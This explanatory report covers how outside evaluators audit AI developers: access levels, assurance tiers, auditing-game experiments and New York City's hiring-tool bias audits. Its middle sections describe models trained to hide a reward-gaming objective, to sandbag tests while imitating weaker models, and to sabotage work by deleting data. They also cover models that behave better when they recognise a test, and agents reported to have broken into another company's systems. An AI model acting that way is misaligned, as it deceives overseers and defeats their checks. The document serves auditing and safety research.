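# How outside AI auditors gain access to developers, and how far they are trusted

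## What outside evaluators need and what developers fear

An outside evaluator, or third-party evaluator, is a person or organization outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or examines its safety practices. Developers test their own systems before release and publish selected results, but they also want to sell those systems, and readers of their safety reports have few ways to check them. Outside evaluators do some of that checking, mostly at developers' invitation. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledge was voluntary, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported, and the US government signalled no regulation for now.

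Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR, which measures how much AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of such systems. Others are companies, such as Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Governments also run institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which have tested models before release. University researchers do this work too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user at the end of 2025.

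### Kinds of outside assessment

In a model test, the evaluator gives a model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some tests measure capabilities, such as hacking; others look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying. The result applies to one version of the model under the test conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about any other setting from such results.

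A review of a company's own report starts from the developer's written argument that a danger is small. The reviewer asks whether the evidence supports that conclusion and what the developer left out. METR did this with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. An incident investigation works backwards from something that has already gone wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes one that three researchers carried out at OpenAI's offices in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

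Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a stated standard. People use the word loosely, and Brundage and colleagues concede that the lightest audit they propose would not count as one in some other industries.

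### Access to the model

The usual terms for access come from software testing. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour, and the activity inside the model as it runs. The evaluator can then search for failures mathematically rather than by guesswork, or train the model a little further to check for hidden dangerous abilities.

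Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this minimum falls well short. Evaluators cannot try every possible input, so they rely on hunches about which ones matter and miss rare failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The two positions are compatible because black-box testing does yield concrete evidence, but only about the inputs evaluators tried.

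Casper and colleagues add a category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documents and internal test results that a developer does not publish. This category is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access, so an evaluator could have a model's weights and still know nothing about how the company decided to release it.

How much additional access helps an auditor depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. When the task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups, extra queries and computing power helped most, because the classifier's outputs already contained the necessary information. When the task was to catch a developer who answered a query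 with the model's response to a different input, an auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Its performance improved as it was shown more of the model's layers.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models, scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfectly separating lies from honest replies. The auditor networks averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. They generalised poorly to new kinds of lie, where the average fell to 0.67, from 0.99 on the kind they had trained on, even with full access and the most data. These are simulations, two of them on toy classifiers, and the exact trade-offs between access and data will not carry over to a commercial model. The finding about substituted answers bears most directly on trust,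 because an evaluator who suspects a developer of doctoring the outputs cannot make up for missing access by asking more questions. Similarly, in an earlier contest between human teams, a team with the weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only black-box access missed.

### Documents, staff, time and the right to publish

Many safety claims are about the company, not the model. A developer may claim that it halts a release when a test result crosses some threshold, but evaluators can't confirm that by querying the model. They need decision logs, incident reports and meeting notes, and interviews with staff about whether people follow the written procedure. They also need enough time to follow up on what they find and enough computing power to run and repeat their tests. Brundage and colleagues would also give them versions of the model with the safeguards off.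 If a model refuses every dangerous request during a test, evaluators learn little about what it could do for a user who found a way around the refusals.

An evaluator without the right to publish may learn a great deal that the public never hears. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that some existing contracts, one of which its reporters saw, bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, 2026, weeks after both had publicly endorsed independent publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI said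 that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text. Government evaluators can also lose the right to publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews.

### What unfamiliarity costs

An evaluator with every permission listed above would still start at a disadvantage, because a newcomer does not know which records exist, what the company's internal terms mean, whom to ask or which tests the staff have already run. For example, if the security team keeps its own list of incidents under another name, an evaluator who asks for all incident reports could miss many incidents even though nobody lied.

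The quickest way for an evaluator to learn where to look is to ask the company. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose begins with an organisation chart and a list of key staff, both supplied by the company. Casper and colleagues point out that internal test results also help, because an evaluator who knows what the developer has tried can design tests that complement it. But the evaluator then depends on the company under examination to know where to look, and the company can steer the evaluator without saying anything false.

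Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating one part of a company as representative of the whole. Newcomers are especially likely to make it. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An evaluator may correctly report that the main product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model that a long-serving employee would know about. The company may also change a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so that the finding no longer applies to the system in use. Or the public interface may be secure while the servers that store the weights are not.

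### Distrust on both sides

Developers have good reasons to limit outsiders' access. Cen and Alur observe that the stronger an evaluator's access, the closer the evaluator comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Even ordinary black-box access has let researchers extract training data from commercial models. Unnamed sources familiar with the discussions told Reuters that developers also fear evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to a rival. Precautions under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Privacy law and export controls also restrict who may see some material.

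Developers also fear unfair findings. A newcomer who misreads an internal term can publish a damaging mistake, so Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors before publication. But a developer can also use that opportunity to press for softer conclusions. Separating secrets from safety findings is difficult too. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

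The public has the opposite worry, that the evaluator has been too accommodating or has been fooled. Evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. State institutes don't depend on developers for money, but they still need their consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Even an honest evaluator can be wrong if the developer withheld a crucial document.

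A short calculation shows how much a clean report is worth. The numbers are an illustration and describe no actual company. Let p be the probability that a system has a serious flaw before anyone looks, and d the chance that the evaluator would detect such a flaw. Assume that the evaluator never raises a false alarm. A clean report can then come about because the system is sound, with probability 1 − p, or because the evaluator missed a flaw, with probability p(1 − d). The two add up to 1 − pd, so the probability of a flaw after a clean report is

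p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p = 0.2, 20 out of 100 such systems are flawed. An evaluator with d = 0.3 catches 6 of them and issues 94 clean reports, 14 of which are about flawed systems. A clean report therefore lowers the reader's probability of a flaw only from 0.20 to about 0.15. With d = 0.9, the evaluator catches 18 and only 2 of the 82 clean reports are about flawed systems, so the probability falls to about 0.02.

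The same arithmetic illustrates both sides' fears. If the developer strikes half of the serious findings before publication without readers learning of it, an evaluator with d = 0.9 is no more informative to them than one with d = 0.45, and the probability of a flaw after a clean report rises to about 0.12. If we instead drop the assumption about false alarms and suppose that the evaluator wrongly accuses one sound system in ten, 8 of 26 adverse findings would concern systems with no serious flaw, and a developer could fairly ask for a hearing before publication.

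### AI Assurance Levels

No reader of an audit knows d, but the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 to AAL-4, offer a rougher guide by stating what the reader must assume in order to trust the conclusions. The scale comes from advocates. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of the leading AI companies (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). His co-authors include staff of METR, which carries out assessments of the kind they recommend. Brundage and his co-authors call their cost figures very uncertain, and their dates for the upper two levels depended on heavy investment starting soon.

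| Level | Duration | Access to models | Estimated cost | Feasible (January 2026 view) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with written reasoning and output probabilities | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
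| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployment settings, with tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor tests one system and reads a limited set of documents about it. The authors call this access black-box, although it includes written reasoning and output probabilities, which make it grey-box under their own glossary. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. Readers of the audit must assume that the company's formal statements are true, that its practice matches the documents and that no undisclosed system matters. The authors count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

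At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers first-hand. It reruns a sample of the company's own tests, asks staff in several departments how decisions are made in practice, and checks that the model it is examining is the one customers use. An audit at this level should catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but the reader still has to assume that the sampled areas represent the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

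An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system, process or decision, and tracks the company's use of computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company pays the auditor. Anyone relying on the audit must still assume that the monitoring equipment works, that nobody has tampered with the hardware supply, and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. The authors think a very sceptical party would refuse to rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

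AAL-4 borrows from arms control and assumes that the company will cheat wherever it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, test samples of hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. A reader of the audit has to assume little more than that nobody has found a way to evade it that its designers don't know about, or a hole in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might one day want this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At both of these levels, the reader has to assume that the company is acting in good faith.

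## An experiment with a hidden objective: what teams with more access found

In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a contest between four teams of researchers. Anthropic had trained a version of its small model Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a goal and conceal it. The teams knew that the model had a secret and had to work out what the goal was. Researchers call such a contest an auditing game. Its advantage over a real audit is that the organisers know the right answer.

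### How Anthropic hid the objective

The hidden objective was to get high scores from a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot that learns them can score well without giving better answers. Anthropic's researchers generated documents describing 52 such biases and trained the model on them. According to the documents, recipes scored higher if they contained chocolate, and other answers scored higher if they recommended a film or urged the user to vote. The researchers then trained the model to act on the biases, and finally to avoid revealing them when questioned. One bias was to give a very low score to any answer admitting that flaws in training might have shaped the model's behaviour, so the objective included not admitting this.

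In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated a simplified version of the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta publishes. The trained model also acted on five biases that the researchers had kept out of the second stage of training, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just a list of habits. Before the last stage, the model readily revealed its objective under automated questioning, but afterwards it almost never did.

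### What the query-only team lacked

Three of the four teams identified the objective, and all three had both the weights and the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and, as Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman note, did not find it.

Anyone who could only query this model would have seen a series of seemingly unrelated odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Their common cause can't be found in any single answer, and Anthropic had trained the model not to reveal it. The training documents contain an explicit description of the cause, so an auditor who searched them for "chocolate" could find the explanation for that habit and then for the others.

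Access to the weights offers another way to find the same connection. In the Llama version, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a single pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model added needless decimals, recommended a film or encouraged voting. The pattern also appeared when the model processed the training documents about the biases, but it responded to chemistry terms and other technical text as well. The researchers ran no contest of their own, so they are unsure whether an auditor would have understood what the pattern meant.

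Access to the training data probably contributed most to the teams' wins, although the contest can't be used to confirm this because the winning teams also had access to the model's internals. Anthropic had even trained the tool for reading those internals on the documents about the biases. In July 2025 it gave the same game to an AI agent equipped with chat, tools for reading internals and a search engine for the training data. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that the agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. Both the data search and the tools for reading internals were key to winning. However, Anthropic had also developed the agent on this game, so the win rates may overstate its ability.

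Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a later round with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. Agents with this tool could succeed without the training data, so access to the model's internals can sometimes be enough.

Auditors with only black-box access could also find traces of the objective, if they knew a particular prompting technique and their interface allowed it. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a passage about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the reward-model biases. At that rate, twenty independent samples would include at least one such clue about nine times in ten. The technique did not work on the Llama version.

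### Few teams and no innocent models

Four teams are a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a one in four chance that it would be the query-only team. Anthropic points out that human auditors vary in skill, that recruiting enough experts for a meaningful sample is nearly impossible, and that nobody can play the same auditing game twice. The objective was also described in the training data. A commercial model could pick up a bad habit that no document describes, and searching the data would then help much less.

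The teams also had no innocent models to clear, so their three successes are not evidence about false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did test for false alarms. Sandbagging is underperformance on a test by a model that could do better. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, with colleagues at Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, prepared two sandbagging models and three innocent ones, and a team of three or four people tried to tell them apart. The team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using detectors that read the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models and missed one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

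The opposing team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. It had also given models that weren't sandbagging strange habits, such as piling up double negatives, which triggered the detectors. Training on a single correct example restored every sandbagger to full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models as well. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do therefore has good reason to ask for permission to train it, even if the result can't establish whether the model was sandbagging. The experiment doesn't give a general error rate, because it involved only one team of auditors and deliberately built adversaries.

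An insider did much better against models that had not been trained in concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, read the agent's reports and the most suspicious transcripts, and sorted all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of transcripts. Bowman studied only the models' behaviour, but he knew the company and the testing system, and a newcomer might have needed much longer.

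### Where querying worked better

To avoid relying on a single model, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers varied how they instilled the behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if at least one was correct.

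| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The user's turn for the model to write, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Opening words imposed on the model's reply, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
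| Summaries of an automated test | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Internal adjustment towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper was a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts and ran them all. On the easiest group of models, the white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, still behind the best black-box methods. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered average success by three or four percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 points.

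Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues had already found a similar order in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying having it. One kind, for example, gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Black-box methods worked best on all three kinds, and white-box methods also helped, but less.

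These results don't contradict the 2025 contest, because they compare ways of examining the model and leave out the training data. They also rely on a generous kind of black-box access. Cywiński and colleagues count having the model complete a half-written user turn as black-box access, but they call this a non-standard facility. The first row of the table describes an evaluator with an ordinary chat window. A developer could allow the better methods without showing anyone the weights, so this is a small concession to ask for.

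### Models that recognise tests

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, before these experiments. At that time, the publicly known outside audits of leading systems had relied on black-box access, with at most some limited documentation. They gave the example of a chatbot that panders to its user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can't rule this out, no matter how many balanced answers it gives. Showing that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one would be much stronger evidence against pandering. Casper and colleagues also expected further training to expose dormant abilities, and in the sandbagging experiment it did. The evidence so far is more mixed on their hopes for reading a model's internals.

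Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, adds a problem that has since become pressing: recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. A deceptive model with this ability could look safe in every test and act differently in use. Apollo is especially concerned with loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only through extreme sacrifice, or not at all.

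Apollo's most direct evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3. Deleting the passages in which the model reasoned about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't always enough to tell whether it is aware of being tested. Anthropic found signs of this awareness in the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases where the model did not mention it, against 0.8% where it did.

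Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to see the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, use versions with weaker safeguards, and train the model further. It also wants them to be able to suppress evaluation awareness if the developer can do so in its own tests. More generally, Apollo says outside evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo does this work for the leading developers and would benefit from the rule. Its o3 result also supports a narrower request than the title suggests, because editing written reasoning takes more than ordinary black-box access but does not require the weights.

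Evidence from a model's internal activity also needs careful interpretation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed AI agents a transcript and asked whether a given change to the prompt would have altered the model's behaviour. Agents with any of three tools for reading internal activity did no better than agents with the transcript alone. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the researchers think that detecting a state such as evaluation awareness can be valuable in itself. But evidence that a model recognised a test does not establish that this changed its behaviour. To find that out, an evaluator has to suppress the awareness and run the test again, which is a good argument for the control that Apollo requests.

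Even if outside auditors had the same access as developers, they would still face the limits of the developers' own methods. A writer at Redwood Research was unsure whether the assessment techniques of the time would, on their own, reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

### Security and skill

Developers can object that white-box access risks leaks. Casper and colleagues answer that evaluators can run white-box tests through a restricted interface or at the developer's premises, without taking the weights away.

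Another reply is that deeper access is wasted on people who can't use it, and AuditBench offers some support. Its agents often failed even when useful evidence was available to them. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. One tool for reading internals pointed to the format of competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Misleading tools did harm, because models adjusted towards honesty reported faults they didn't have and the agents followed these false leads. The agents were built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and were not human experts, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap between having evidence and using it.

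The objection about skill applies to black-box work too. The same three methods that did no better than chat when the agent wrote its own prompts were the best in the study when a helper wrote them. The need for skill is a reason to give evaluators working tools and time to practise rather than to refuse them access. Taylor and colleagues let their auditors develop and check most of their methods before the timed audit began. AuditBench tuned its methods on 12 practice models, and its white-box tools went through several rounds of filtering before an agent could use their output. An outside evaluator who first sees a developer's model a few weeks before release has no such practice on it, unless the developer supplies its own tools and someone to explain them.

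## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City was the first jurisdiction to make companies hire outside auditors for commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 5, 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or screens people for hiring or promotion. The organisers of Anthropic's contest gave each team its material, whereas a New York auditor has to get it from two companies. The employer uses the software but usually leases it from a vendor. Both may hold records the auditor needs, and only the employer has a legal duty to ensure that an audit takes place.

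### What the law requires

New York City bars employers and employment agencies from using a covered hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, limits coverage to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other factor, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how their staff use the scores.

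The auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit or have a financial interest in either. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the tool has been audited, according to the department's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

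Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit date, the data source, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. This law doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. An employer that skips the audit or the notices risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

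### The impact ratio

The audit itself can be a short calculation. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and its impact ratio is

selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

The auditor calculates this ratio for the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

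In an invented example, a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants (30%) from group A and 30 of 150 (20%) from group B. Group B's impact ratio is 20% divided by 30%, or about 0.67, well below four fifths.

Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their group, and the tool selected 25 of them. If all 50 belong to B, B's selection rate rises to 55 out of 200, or 27.5%, and its ratio rises to about 0.92. If they all belong to A, A's rate rises to 85 out of 250, or 34%, and B's ratio falls to about 0.59. Mixed cases can be more extreme. If the 25 successful applicants belong to A and the 25 rejected ones to B, the ratio is about 0.45, and in the reverse case B has the higher selection rate. The auditor's conclusion therefore depends on demographic data that the employer may never have collected and that the department forbids auditors to infer.

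Someone who reads only the published summary knows even less, because the employer has to publish the number of applicants with no recorded group but not how many of them the tool selected. In the example, a reader would learn that there were 50 such applicants but not that the tool selected 25 of them. If all 50 belonged to B, B's selection rate could be anything from 15% to 40%, compared with 30% for A.

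*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group whose impact ratio was being calculated, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they distributed the missing applicants in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

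Even when the data are complete, one selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In a sample table in the department's rule, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report the group's size and selection rate.

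### Getting records from employers and vendors

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people who worked with the new law, including auditors and lawyers, between July and December 2023. Interviewees found the calculations easy but the data hard to get. Because the law put no duty on vendors, the employer and the auditor had to persuade the vendor to cooperate. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive data, and two interviewees said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had prevented them from getting necessary data. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said that getting the data had required some aggression. Auditors who did get access often worked through an interface or database that showed only a limited set of records.

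Some employers also limited auditors' access to data. One interviewee said that some clients were "frugal" with their data and gave full access only after the first results had shown a problem, so an auditor whose first results look good may never see the rest. Other clients had collected no data on ethnicity or gender and concluded that their hiring could not be biased. One client with no record of gender assumed that half of its applicants were women, because about half of the US population is. Interviewees also said that auditors were still inferring race and sex from people's names, despite the ban.

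A file that looked complete could still mislead an auditor. The department had no specific rule about which past records an audit should cover, and asked only that the summary explain any limits. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that would give excellent results. An employer or vendor could do the same before handing over the file, and an outside auditor who had never seen the full database would have little chance of noticing.

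Interviewees disagreed about how close an auditor should be to the client. Many had audited companies they already worked with. One said that helping clients manage their data better had made a better audit possible, which is plausible, since so many of the obstacles came from poor records. Others thought that anyone who gives advice is no longer an auditor, and two of them avoided calling themselves auditors for that reason. Two worried that the fee could affect independence. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and regarded it as independent, although the rule excludes anyone who works for the employer. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and got 16 interviews, and some auditors with published audits declined. The study is good evidence that these obstacles existed but can't show how common each one was.

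### Employers that published nothing

For the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and recruitment profiles of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

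These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. Those employers might have used no such software, decided that their software fell outside the definition, been waiting for an auditor, or posted a report somewhere the students didn't look. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest should have. Their sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students submitted no applications, so they could not have seen notices sent only to applicants.

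Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Employers have reason to keep a low impact ratio private, because it would be useful evidence for a rejected applicant who wants to sue or for the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not posting an audit at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case could cost much more.

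The published results are consistent with employers withholding unfavourable ones. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.8, yet auditors had said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule. One employer had removed its report, which contained ratios below 0.8 for two groups, before the students began. It may have stopped using the tool, but it did not reply when the researchers asked. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence does not prove selective publication.

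The results looked less favourable in the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled a year later, where 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings can be reconciled because an audit that follows the department's sample tables contains 23 ratios, and a single one below 0.8, perhaps for a very small group, is enough to place the audit in the 53%.

### How the city enforced the law

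Enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain about it. In September 2024 the department said it had received no complaints about the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports a total of two complaints in two years.

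In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit that judged the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that three quarters of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to report a problem went to the wrong place. It also reports that the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17.

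The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit. Like the Cornell students, the city could not tell which employers the law covered. But employers' silence doesn't explain the gap between one problem and seventeen, because the more careful reviewers checked the same companies.

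The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. In 2026 the city also passed Local Law 25 (New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026), which requires a study of how such tools affect employees but does not change the audit. In August, a legal commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's findings as the main news about Local Law 144. It discussed them alongside a change to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. Local Law 144 only requires employers to measure and publish the disparity.

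### Is the narrow calculation worth having?

The calculation suits outside auditors because it requires only counts of applicants and selections by group, not the model's weights or any understanding of how the vendor built it. The audit firm Eticas has automated the work, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), which also reports problems with the reliability of the data. Outputs were also enough for this kind of comparison in the simulations by Goyal and colleagues. A fixed formula should also make employers comparable and leave an auditor less room to please a client.

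Auditors have applied New York's formula in different ways. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let the auditor decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

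A more serious objection is that readers may learn very little about an employer from the ratio it posts, even if the ratio is correct. An employer may use records pooled from several companies if it contributed its own, or only other companies' records if it has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer itself. If there are too few past records, the auditor may use test data, as happened in 16% of the reports. Some of these audits used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such results don't show how the tool affects real applicants.

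For tools that give each applicant a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. But employers set their own cut-offs, often far from the median. If two groups each have 100 applicants, and 50 from each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 people, and 16 of them come from the first group and 4 from the second, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. The auditor could calculate this from the same scores, but would first have to ask the employer for its cut-off.

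The audit also leaves out age and disability, and it examines the tool but not the recruiters who act on its output. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners who conduct these audits, treats the required calculation as a minimum and a purely mathematical view of bias as insufficient.

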